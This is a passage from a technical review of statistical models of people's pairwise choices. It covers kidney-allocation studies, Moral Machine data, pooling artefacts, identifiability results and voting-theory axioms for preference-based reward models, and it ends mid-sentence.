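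Without the repeated questions, almost every pair in the data appears only once for each person, so the data contain hardly any of the choice frequencies that the axioms describe. They also provide no direct measure of how well a perfect model could predict. Boerstler and colleagues found that people gave their usual answer to the repeated questions 96.1 percent of the time in Study One and 93.1 percent in Study Two. But the researchers wrote those questions to be either easy or controversial, so these figures don't show the maximum accuracy a model could reach on random pairs.

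In Study One, both versions of the model and logistic regression average 0.90 accuracy. In Study Two, the cross-entropy version averages 0.90, while the hinge version and logistic regression average 0.89. The difference of 0.01 is about one answer in a person's test set of 99 and is small next to the standard deviation of 0.05 across people. One would need each person's difference to judge whether it is more than chance. Cousins and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as comparable for all participants.

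Flexibility alone did not help. The Bradley-Terry model with neural network scores can closely approximate any additive or conditional model with a logistic link, but it averages only 0.78 in Study Two. With a few hundred answers per person, a model's constraints and training matter as much as the rules it can represent. The drift diffusion model, which treats a choice as the result of evidence building up to a threshold, did no better than logistic regression even though it also used people's response times.

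The case for using the new model on human data depends on its readable scores. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths argue from computational learning theory that converting a predictive model into an interpretable one of comparable accuracy is sometimes computationally intractable. That is a good reason to fit readable scores from the start, but readable scores can still be wrong. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are needed to establish whether people understand and trust the models.

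### Whether the context attribute helps

The paper does not compare models of human choices with and without a context attribute. The selection procedure tries each attribute as the context but never tries leaving the context out, so it reports a context even for a person whose attributes don't interact. Logistic regression has no context attribute, but it also requires linear scores, so if it did worse, the cause could be the missing context or the missing curves. The generalized additive model allows curves, but Cousins and colleagues don't say whether it has their model's other constraints, such as scores that only rise or only fall.

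Even if they had made the comparison, accuracy might not have revealed a real interaction. In the earlier example with four patients, the true model's totals are 0 and 1 for the patients without dependents and 1.5 for both patients with one. An additive model that gives 1 point for a dependent and 0.5 for a high life gain produces totals of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It predicts the same winner as the true model in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, both patients have a dependent and the person chooses at random, so any prediction is right half the time. The two models therefore have the same expected accuracy, however many choices the person makes.

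Cross-entropy on held-out answers would distinguish them, because it also depends on the predicted probabilities. The additive model predicts that the person will choose the high-gain patient 62 percent of the time whether both patients have a dependent or neither does. The true figures are 50 percent when both do and 73 percent when neither does.

Boerstler and colleagues used a simulated policy to measure another problem, the limited sample. In Study One, the policy always favors the patient with more dependents. It breaks ties by favoring the patient who drank less, then the one with fewer crimes, then the one with more life to gain. Weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level reproduce the policy exactly, so logistic regression can represent it. Boerstler and colleagues applied the policy to the questions from each session, fitted a separate model to each session's answers, and compared the models'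 predictions for all possible pairs. Although the policy never changed, two logistic regressions fitted to it agreed on only 90.3 percent of pairs on average. Each session has about 60 answers. Cousins and colleagues used more, but their conditional model also has many more parameters to learn.

### Participant P4

Cousins and colleagues illustrate the human results with one participant in Study One, P4. In P4's model, fitted with hinge loss, dependents and drinking have large scores and crimes have scores near zero. Going from zero to one dependent matters much more than going from one to two. Life gain matters only for patients with no dependents, and the scores for life gain and drinking have thresholds for some numbers of dependents.

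Logistic regression also shows that dependents and drinking matter most and that crimes hardly matter, but its form cannot represent the other findings. The first three levels of the decision tree show the interaction and the large effect of the first dependent, but they do not show that crimes are irrelevant. The conditional model correctly predicts 78 percent of P4's held-out answers, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression and 70 percent for the decision tree.

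P4 is not a typical participant, since an accuracy of 0.78 is two standard deviations below the Study One average. The conditional model beat logistic regression by about two answers in a test set of 115, while accuracy varied across the 20 random splits by 0.05 for the conditional model and 0.04 for logistic regression. The splits all reuse the same answers, so they are not 20 independent tests. An additive model with a threshold for dependents and no interaction could also explain the better prediction.

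Random pairs rarely show the interaction directly. Among 383 random pairs, the patients would differ only in life gain in about three where neither has dependents, and in about six where both have one dependent or both have two. The interaction has to be estimated mostly from pairs that differ in several attributes, so the estimate depends on the rest of the model being right.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the result is. The interaction is the effect of two extra decades of life in patients without dependents minus the same effect in patients with them. If P4 gave the average number of answers, and these are about as noisy as an accuracy of 0.78 suggests, the interaction's standard error is about 0.5 in log-odds, even if all 383 answers go into the fit. An interaction of 1, as in the example with four patients, would be only two standard errors from zero. A program that fits interactions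 for 55 people will find some of that size by chance.

### How to test P4's rule

More targeted questions could show whether P4's score for life gain varies with the patient's dependents. They could also test whether P4 instead compares the two patients' dependents first and considers life gain only if neither has any, a possibility that random pairs leave open. Such a rule is not a conditional score because it depends on the other patient.

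The table lists the predictions for three kinds of question. The percentages are based on the totals from the four-patient example, with a low life gain of one decade and a high one of three. In each question, both patients have the same drinking and criminal history.

| Reading of P4 | Neither has dependents: chooses high gain over low | Both have one dependent: chooses high gain over low | One dependent against none: effect of raising the other patient's gain |
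|---|---|---|---|
| Additive scores | Same as next column | Same as previous column | Patient with a dependent wins less often |
| Life-gain score depends on dependents | 73% | 50% | Falls from 82% to 62% |
| Life gain only breaks ties between patients without dependents | 73% | 50% | No change |

The first two kinds of question test the constant-effect condition, so the result does not depend on the link function. P4 would need to answer about 70 questions of each kind to distinguish 73 from 50 percent with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. For the last column, P4 would need to answer about 80 questions with the low gain and 80 with the high gain. The total is roughly 300 questions, fewer than the average participant in Study One answered.

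The researcher could vary the shared drinking and criminal history so that P4 does not notice the repetition, as long as the mix is the same for every kind of question. Spreading all the questions evenly over the sessions would also help, because P4's rule may change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people over three to five sessions and concluded that it is hard to tell from choices alone how an individual's decision process changes. If the questions are evenly spread, switching between additive rules would not look like an interaction, because each rule, and therefore any mixture of them, predicts equal frequencies in the first two columns.

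If P4's answers matched the middle row, they would support a conditional score, but the context attribute could still be either dependents or life gain. To decide between them, the researcher would need to work out what each description predicts for a new value, such as a gain of five decades, before asking P4 about it.

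## What people say about their decisions, and how stable the decisions are

Keswani and colleagues asked people how they choose between patients, in the interviews that inspired the simulated decision-makers. Between January and July 2024, they spoke to 20 US adults recruited online and asked each to imagine joining a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which attributes should matter, then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs. The first pair required a trade-off between two attributes that the participant considered relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' studies, where many people had changed their answers to them. The interviewees also disagreed with each other about these two pairs, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

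Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated an attribute nonlinearly in some other way. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. These figures include only what came up in conversation, so other participants may have used thresholds without mentioning them.

### The rules people described

One participant saw dependents "maybe as more binary", because the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some participants counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years, the average life expectancy on dialysis. Additive scores can represent both rules, because a threshold on a patient's own value only rules out a straight-line score. Keswani and colleagues, however, write that thresholds violate the additivity assumption of linear models.

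A threshold on the gap between two patients does rule out additive scores. Seven participants set aside small differences in attributes they otherwise cared about. Another called years of life "the number one priority" and looked at dependents only if two patients were close on it. Suppose "close" means within three years, and patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 12 and has one, and C would gain 14 and has none. This participant would then choose A over B and B over C because of dependents, but C over A because of years, and no total scores can reproduce this cycle.

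Two participants said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young, which suggests that the dependents are too. A conditional model can represent this rule with age as the context attribute. But the patient descriptions did not give anyone's age, so no model of these choices could have found the rule.

| Reported rule | Additive scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
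| Dependents count only as "some" or "none" | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting time counts only above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Each favorable attribute earns a patient a point, whoever the rival is | Yes | Yes |
| Later attributes only break exact ties on earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
| Dependents count only if the patient is young | No | Yes |
| A patient earns a point for each attribute on which they beat the rival | No | No |
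| Small differences between patients do not count | No | No |
| Later attributes count when patients are close on earlier ones | No | No |

Some statements are hard to assign to a row. For example, one participant gave a patient "3 points" for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and gave the other patient two points for work hours and waiting time. This rule is additive if normal weight earns a point whoever the other patient is, but it is tallying if each point goes to whichever patient is better on that feature.

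Another participant reported giving waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, because the patients were "more similar" in other ways. The weight may have been the same in both pairs, although the report suggests that it depended on the pairing. In an additive model, waiting time decides more choices when the other differences are small, even though its scores stay the same.

Keswani and colleagues learned less from general questions about strategy than from the reasons people gave for particular choices. The interviewers described five strategies, from going with one's gut to adding up priority weights, and most participants said adding up weights matched their own process best. When asked for the weights, they could say only which attributes mattered more. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

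The four participants who changed their opinions did so while explaining them. One was torn over a patient's ability to work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it now seemed to indicate quality of life. Some of the uncertain participants wanted information that the descriptions left out. If they made different assumptions about the missing information on different days, they could give different answers about the same two patients even though their values hadn't changed.

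### How often answers change

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people changed their answers by repeating some questions in each of the ten sessions, varying only the order of presentation. In controversial scenarios, people changed their answers 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, compared with about 4 to 7 percent across all the repeated questions. Someone who answered by tossing a coin in each session would depart from their own more frequent answer about 38 percent of the time. Answers changed most in scenarios that people found difficult, and people also tended to disagree with one another about the scenarios in which their own answers changed.

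In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues showed 404 people six scenarios twice in every session, describing each patient by eight attributes. In two scenarios, seven attributes favored one patient and one favored the other. The other four scenarios were more evenly split, such as four attributes against four. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the scenario, and did so less often in the two lopsided scenarios.

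These rates are consistent with an additive model. With a logistic link and fixed scores, a person picks the lower-scoring patient 18 percent of the time if the totals differ by 1.5, and 10 percent if they differ by 2.2. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable in difficult scenarios, and they take this as evidence that the instability is not just random noise. But they define a scenario as difficult when the two patients' fitted totals are close, and random noise around fixed scores also changes the most answers in those scenarios.

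They also found less stable answers among people whose fitted models spread importance over many attributes. Weighing more information may make people's answers less stable. Noise could also explain the result, because a model fitted to nearly random answers tends to spread importance widely.

### Noise, drift and a new rule

Suppose a person answers the same question in ten sessions and chooses patient A in about 70 percent of them. The table gives three explanations. Its last column shows how often the two answers would agree if the question appeared twice in each session.

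| Explanation | Chance of choosing A | Average | Agreement within a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around fixed scores | 70% in every session | 70% | 58% |
| Drifting scores | Falls steadily from 97% to 43% | 70% | 64% |
| A new rule | 100% in seven sessions, then 0% in three | 70% | 100% |

If an analyst pools the sessions, all three people appear to favor A with log-odds of 0.85. This is correct only for the first person. The second now slightly favors B, and the third always chooses B, so a system that follows the pooled model would choose the wrong patient for both.

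The order of the answers helps to tell these explanations apart. If the noise is constant and three of the ten answers are for B, the chance that those three come last is 1 in 120. Repeating questions within a session also helps, but perfect agreement within sessions does not prove that a person has adopted a new rule. Someone whose answers depend on their mood that day could also answer consistently within each session and switch back and forth between sessions. The larger survey repeated questions both within and between sessions, but its stability measure combines the two.

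Changing rules partway through can also create a false interaction. Suppose a person considers only dependents in the first half of the sessions and only life gain in the second half. In each half, the patient who is better on the attribute being considered wins 95.3 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 3. In the pooled data, a patient who is better on one attribute and equal on the other wins 72.6 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.98. A patient who is better on both still has log-odds of 3, about 1 more than the sum of the two separate effects. An analyst using only the pooled data would conclude that dependents and life gain reinforce each other, although neither rule contains an interaction.

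Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decide by fitting a separate logistic regression to each person's answers from each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Constant noise would not produce this decline, so something probably changed for some people.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models. The largest group, 153 people, was in the less stable half on both. Keswani and colleagues describe this group as making significant updates to the importance of attributes, but allow that its answers may simply be more random. The evidence for updating is weak, because the measure of change is a running total of squared differences between successive models. It can never fall,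 and noisy answers make it rise faster because each model has eight weights fitted to about 60 choices.

The 196 people with more stable answers showed a clearer pattern, with their models depending more on the most important attribute as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system should probably follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons, because the choices alone do not show which happened.

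### Testing self-reports against choices

The reasons people give for their choices are useful only if they know how they choose. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people often don't, and that their explanations are largely inferences made afterward. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with each option described by nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts.

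The weights that participants reported closely matched the weights the researchers inferred from their choices. The average within-person correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Part of this match was easy to achieve because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

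People could have inferred their weights from memories of their choices, so Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the choosers had some knowledge that their choices did not reveal.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The three shortcuts were relying on one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they used, and noting only which option was better on each attribute. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants correctly reported which of these they had used, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. The first two shortcuts are compatible with additive scores, while the third is a form of tallying. People's reports are therefore less reliable about how they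 combine attributes, which is what we need to know to choose between additive scores and rules that depend on the pairing.

These results may not carry over to kidney allocation. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and people have less reason to hide a preference about kitchens than one about patients with criminal records. The fitted models also assumed fixed weights and no interactions, so the study could not test whether people can accurately report when one attribute changes the effect of another.

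In a more limited test within the larger kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues asked people who completed all five sessions to rate how much each attribute had influenced them, then compared the ratings with each attribute's importance in the fitted models. The mismatch was greatest among people with stable answers (p = 0.05 for the differences between groups), who seemed to use few attributes but reported using more. They may have overstated how much they considered, or they may have used some attributes only to break ties. Such attributes would rarely affect their choices, but they would be right to call them relevant. Measurement also matters, since *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the match between people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI responses depended on how the researchers measured the attributes.

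### Asking about the context

Self-reports are most useful when two descriptions predict the same choices. In the earlier example with four patients, either dependents or life gain could be the context attribute, and people's reasons might help to decide between them. One interviewee chose a patient with a dependent partly because ten more years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". By this reasoning, the value of ten years depends on whether the patient has a child, which makes dependents the natural context attribute.

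Researchers can also infer what matters to people from their choices, then ask them to confirm it. In one condition of the experiments in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model described in plain language the three dimensions it inferred were most important to a person, and the person affirmed or removed each one. A similar procedure could offer people both descriptions of an interaction. Agreement with a description would be weaker evidence than an unprompted reason, because people may accept any plausible account of themselves.

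In either case, the researcher should turn the answer into a prediction about new patients. If the interviewee means that a parent needs only enough time to raise a child, going from 20 to 30 extra years should matter less for a patient with a young child than for one without children. If the interviewee's choices don't show this difference, the remark explains one decision, but a model should not apply it as a rule to others.

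## Moral Machine choices pooled over many people

The kidney studies collected hundreds of answers from each of a few dozen people. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries, but asked each participant about only thirteen dilemmas, too few to fit a separate model to each person. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) therefore fitted one model to everybody's choices.

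The data are the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are made up of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and each kind has a score. A group's total score is the sum of its members' scores, minus a penalty if the car has to swerve to save the group and another if the group is crossing illegally. A logistic function turns the difference between the two totals into the probability of saving one group over the other. This additive model has 22 parameters, and it correctly predicted 75.6 percent of the decisions in dilemmas that were not used to fit it.

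A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters served as the comparison. It received the same facts about each dilemma but did not have to combine them by addition, and it predicted 76.8 percent of the decisions. According to a preliminary version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network needed more than about 100,000 decisions to outperform the additive model.

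The network's advantage is only 12 decisions in 1,000, but the additive model makes large errors in some kinds of dilemma. In one case from the preliminary version, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat is crossing legally. People saved the woman 78 percent of the time. The network predicted 80 percent and the additive model 41 percent, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference between the woman's score and the cat's.

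### Correcting the model against the network

Researchers usually improve a model by looking at where it disagrees most with the data. With millions of different dilemmas, the largest disagreements often come from bad data. The largest in the Moral Machine data was over a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4 percent chose to kill the people, compared with 11 to 26 percent in 44 similar dilemmas. A fault in the data, such as one person answering many times, seems a more likely explanation than noise, which is what Agrawal and colleagues call the result. Sampling error cannot turn a rate of about 20 percent into 99.4 percent among 649 independent answers.

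Their method, scientific regret minimization, compares the simple model with the network's predictions instead. Let f be the true choice rate in a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction, n the network's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. The average squared disagreements are then

with the data: E(f − g)² + σ²

with the network: E(f − g)² + 2E(f − g)(n − f) + E(n − f)²

The first term in each line is the simple model's real error. The network is the better guide to this error when its own error adds less than σ², counting the middle term for errors related to the simple model's. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed this held once the network predicted better than the simple model.

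They inspected the largest disagreements by hand, looked for a common theme, added a feature to the simple model and repeated the process. The table shows the results.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 0.630 |
| Character scores only | 0.719 |
| Additive model with both | 0.756 |
| Plus six group contrasts | 0.760 |
| Plus further contrasts | 0.764 |
| Plus two-way combinations | 0.764 |
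| Plus three-way combinations | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Table lookup | 0.804 |

The six contrasts are humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status. The Moral Machine's designers built their dilemmas around these contrasts without telling participants. Recognizing a contrast requires checking every character on both sides, so ordinary interactions are a poor substitute. When Agrawal and colleagues instead started with 1,562 features, including two- and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those that did not clearly matter, accuracy never exceeded 0.759.

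A contrast depends on both groups, so the corrected model is no longer additive. For example, the larger group gets the same bonus no matter how many more members it has. The simulated decision-maker DM1 treated life gain this way, and no total scores can reproduce that.

The table lookup predicts that each person will make the majority choice in a dilemma, but it finds that majority from the same answers it is tested on, so its accuracy is too high to be a realistic target. If people are evenly split on a dilemma and only five of them answer it, the lookup gets 69 percent of those answers right on average, although nobody could predict new answers correctly more than half the time.

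The manual step limits how many features researchers can find. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates the loop, replacing the network with a general model of human choice and the researcher with a language model.

### Three interactions and their tests

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and each person judged fourteen of the test dilemmas.

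The first pattern is that people favor criminals over dogs less strongly than they favor other humans over dogs. The corrected model gives humans a bonus over animals but removes most of it when the humans are criminals. In the experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 percent of the time, 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

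Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, in which people deny criminals a protection that they give other humans. But an additive model with a low score for criminals predicts the same result. Distinguishing these explanations would also have required choices between a criminal and another man. When there was no crossing signal, people saved the man over the dog 85 or 89 percent of the time, depending on the car's position, and the criminal over the dog 68 or 71 percent. With a logistic link, additive scores then imply that people would save the man over the criminal about three times in four. A clearly lower rate would suggest that people penalize criminals more when the alternative is an animal than when it is another man.

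The second pattern concerns children who cross illegally. In one dilemma, the car must hit either a girl or an old woman. In another, a younger woman stands beside each of them. The two younger women have the same score, so they cancel in an additive model, and people should spare the girl's side equally often in both dilemmas. This tests the constant-effect condition, so the result does not depend on the link function.

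In the Moral Machine data, the condition nearly held when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, with differences of at most 3 percentage points. When the child's side was crossing illegally, adding the adults lowered that side's chances of being saved by 11 to 13 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, for breaking the rules. A conditional score can represent this by applying a smaller penalty for illegal crossing to groups that contain only children.

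The experiment gave weaker support. The table shows how often people saved the child's side when it was crossing illegally.

| Child and car | Moral Machine, child alone | Moral Machine, with adult | Experiment, child alone | Experiment, with adult | p in experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, car heading for him | 64% | 52% | 64% | 71% | 0.024 |
| Girl, car heading for her | 66% | 53% | 65% | 70% | 0.152 |
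| Boy, car heading for other side | 72% | 60% | 75% | 81% | 0.030 |
| Girl, car heading for other side | 72% | 61% | 73% | 81% | 0.001 |

Three of the four predicted differences were significant. Agrawal and colleagues predicted no difference in eight dilemmas, but one of these showed a significant difference (p = 0.013). With a standard correction for twelve tests, only the result in the last row of the table would remain significant.

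As printed, the experimental figures show that adding an adult helped the child's side, the opposite of the Moral Machine result. The paper's text describes the effect in the predicted direction, so the column headings may be swapped. The reported tests cannot settle this because they check only whether two percentages differ.

The magnitude of the difference averaged 6.5 points when the children were crossing illegally and 2.0 points otherwise. On the log-odds scale, the two averages differ by about two standard errors, so the experiment provides only modest evidence that the effect of adding an adult depends on the signal.

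The third pattern appeared when a man and a woman, or a large person and an athlete, were on opposite sides. With no crossing signal, the chance of saving the person in the car's path was about halfway between the chances for legal and illegal crossing if that person was the woman or the athlete, but well below halfway if it was the man or the large person. All eight predictions held in the experiment. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they value more.

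### How pooling creates interactions

All these results come from pooled answers, and pooling can make attributes appear to interact even when each person's scores are additive. Suppose half of the participants care only about age, so that being young adds 3 to the log-odds and crossing legally adds nothing. The other half care only about the law, with a weight of 0 for being young and 3 for crossing legally.

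| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pool | Log-odds in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young against old, same legal status | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| Lawful against unlawful, same age | 50% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| Young and lawful against old and unlawful | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 3.0 |

The joint effect of youth and lawfulness is about 1.05 larger than the sum of their separate effects, although nobody in the pool thinks that the two reinforce each other. The error arises because pooling averages probabilities, while scores add in log-odds. A wrong link function or a change of rules halfway through a study also makes the joint effect larger than the sum.

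The false interaction does not even fit the pooled choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) states that a pool follows the Bradley-Terry model only if the odds for every pair are a ratio of two numbers, one for each option. If we start from an old, unlawful pedestrian and make the two changes one after the other, each step has odds of 2.65. Under the model, the odds for both changes together should therefore be 2.65 × 2.65, or about 7.0, but in the pool they are 20.1.

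Comparing a young person with an old one when both are lawful reveals the problem. If the interaction were real, and one person's total scores produced the joint effect of 3.0 and the separate effects of 0.98, the young person would beat the old one with log-odds of 3.0 − 0.98 = 2.02, a probability of 88 percent. In the pool, the probability stays at 72.6 percent. Like switching between additive rules, pooling people with additive scores never violates the constant-effect condition, as long as the same mix of people answers both questions.

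### How much pooling could explain

Pooling cannot explain the result about children. The extra adults are the same on both sides, so if everyone's scores were additive, adding those adults would have made no difference.

Pooling could explain why the model needed a bonus for humans over animals. Suppose everyone adds 2 to the log-odds of saving a side that crosses legally when the other side crosses illegally. Suppose also that 80 percent of people add 6 for a human over a cat, and the rest have no preference between the two. Without a crossing signal, people save the human 90 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.17. An analyst who subtracts 2 for illegal crossing would predict that people save an unlawful human over a lawful cat 54 percent of the time. The true figure is 81 percent, because the law almost never changes the decision of those who strongly prefer humans. The additive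 model made the same kind of error about the pregnant woman and the cat.

Pooling also accounts well for the third pattern. Suppose 60 percent of people always save whoever is crossing legally in these dilemmas, the other 40 percent ignore the signal, and the two groups behave alike when there is no signal. Additive scores can represent both groups, because a large enough score for lawfulness outweighs every other difference. Averaged over legal and illegal crossing, the first group saves the person in the car's path exactly half the time. The pool's average is therefore 0.6 × 50 percent plus 0.4 × the rate without a signal. The table compares this average with the Moral Machine data.

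| Person in the car's path | Saved without a signal | Average of legal and illegal, observed | Average predicted by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 19% | 39% | 38% |
| Woman | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Old man | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Old woman | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Large man | 18% | 37% | 37% |
| Male athlete | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| Large woman | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| Female athlete | 46% | 47% | 48% |

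The mixture has one adjustable number and comes within 2 points of all eight averages without assuming any benefit of the doubt. A share of 30 percent also comes within 2 points of the four averages in the experiment that differed significantly from the rate without a signal. The fit does not prove that these two groups exist. A stronger test would use the separate rates for legal and illegal crossing. The mixture predicts that people save a man in the car's path 68 percent of the time if he is crossing legally and 8 percent if he is crossing illegally.

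Part of the asymmetry would appear even if everyone had the same additive scores, because the test averages probabilities. Suppose people save someone 19 percent of the time without a signal, and a signal raises or lowers the log-odds by 1. The rates with a signal are then 39 and 8 percent, which average 23 percent rather than 19.

### Recovering the people behind a pool

Anonymous choices usually cannot show whether a pool contains different kinds of people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous forced choice per person identifies only the overall balance between two options. An even split could mean that everyone is torn, that half the people firmly prefer each option, or that everyone would rather not choose. Allowing people to abstain shows how many would rather not choose, and asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement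 persists.

In the example of age and law, two answers about a young and an old pedestrian disagree 39.8 percent of the time when they come from different people, and 29.5 percent of the time on average when they come from the same person. If everyone had the same 72.6 percent chance of saving the young pedestrian, both figures would be 39.8 percent. Researchers could therefore detect a mixture by asking each person a few questions more than once, even if each person gives too few answers to fit an individual model.

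Recovering each group's scores is harder. If two groups of unknown size each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, four options give seven unknowns (three free scores per group and one group's share) but only six pairs. Five options give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Fang and colleagues report a proof that with five or more options, all compared with one another, the choice probabilities determine both groups' scores except in special cases. Longer rankings also help. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four options in which complete rankings separate two groups that shorter rankings cannot. In its simulations with three or four groups, a method that used only pairs did no better than guessing.

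*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) gives a more positive result. Two people each answer every question, without revealing who gave which answer. Like Thierry, they have to make two options exactly equal. For example, if a car with a range of 200 kilometers costs €30,000, what price would make a car with a range of 400 kilometers equally good? The answers might be €34,000 and €43,000.

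Each new pair of answers could belong to the two people in either order, so the number of possibilities can double with every question. Auriau and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each attribute's score consists of straight segments with known endpoints, and by asking questions that cross from one segment to the next. Suppose that below 200 kilometers, an extra 100 kilometers is worth €2,000 to one person and €5,000 to the other. Above 200 kilometers, the answers are €3,000 and €4,000, but we don't know which person gave which answer. We then ask what an increase from 150 to 250 kilometers is worth.

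| Who gave the €3,000 answer | First person's value for 150 to 250 km | Second person's value |
|---|---|---|
| First person | €1,000 + €1,500 = €2,500 | €2,500 + €2,000 = €4,500 |
| Second person | €1,000 + €2,000 = €3,000 | €2,500 + €1,500 = €4,000 |

The two possibilities predict different pairs of answers, so the new answers show which is right. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of such questions always determines both people's additive scores, up to the usual choice of zero points and units. The theorem requires noiseless answers and covers exactly two people, so it does not apply to the Moral Machine, where an unknown number of different kinds of people each gave a noisy choice.

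### One set of scores for many people

An AI system may need a single set of scores even if people disagree. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats differences between people as noise around a shared ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such a fit satisfies two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the fitted scores rank the preferred option higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if linear scores can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit returns that ranking.

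They proved that a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores can violate both conditions, even if everyone provides a complete ranking and has linear scores. The same holds for hinge loss and many other convex measures of error. The table adapts their counterexample, with specific numbers for the weights and distances.

| Option | Attributes | Score for 60% of people (weights 1 and 4) | Score for 40% of people (weights −1 and 0) |
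|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.99, 1 | 5.99 | −1.99 |
| B | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.99, 1 | 4.99 | −0.99 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because C′ is higher on the second attribute and the minority because it is lower on the first. But 60 percent prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Because these three shares are equal, the best fit places B about halfway between A and C. B is halfway between them on the first attribute but not on the second, so the fit gives the second attribute almost no weight. The fitted weights are close to 0.27 and 0, which puts C′ just below C and contradicts the unanimous preference. The fitted ranking also violates majority consistency, because it differs from the ranking held by 60 percent of people, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

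The violation of Pareto optimality depends on the scores being linear. If every option has its own unrestricted score and all pairs are equally common, the model ranks options by total wins, which always agrees with unanimous preferences but not always with majority ones. Adding interactions to a pooled model can therefore make its ranking fairer even if attributes don't interact in any individual's preferences.

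Fitting only the majority's choice in each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no rule using only those majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear scores. Their alternative considers only rankings that linear scores can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts first the option that wins the most majority contests, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. This rule satisfies both conditions and is efficient to compute.

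The theorem shows that violations are possible but doesn't show that they are common. The additive model of the Moral Machine contradicts the majority in some dilemmas, including the one with the pregnant woman and the cat. These contradictions would violate the majority condition only if some other linear scores agreed with the majority in every dilemma, which Agrawal and colleagues did not test.

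## Comparisons of language-model responses

When people compare two answers from a language model, the answers don't come with a list of attributes, so the analyst has to decide what counts as an attribute and how to measure it. Standard reward modeling skips this step and fits a Bradley-Terry model with one total score per response, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a useful approximation.

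Other reward models build the total from attributes. According to *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), a model called ArmoRM estimates 19 attributes of each response, and a separate network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each attribute gets. The total score is then

b(p) + w₁(p)a₁ + … + wₙ(p)aₙ

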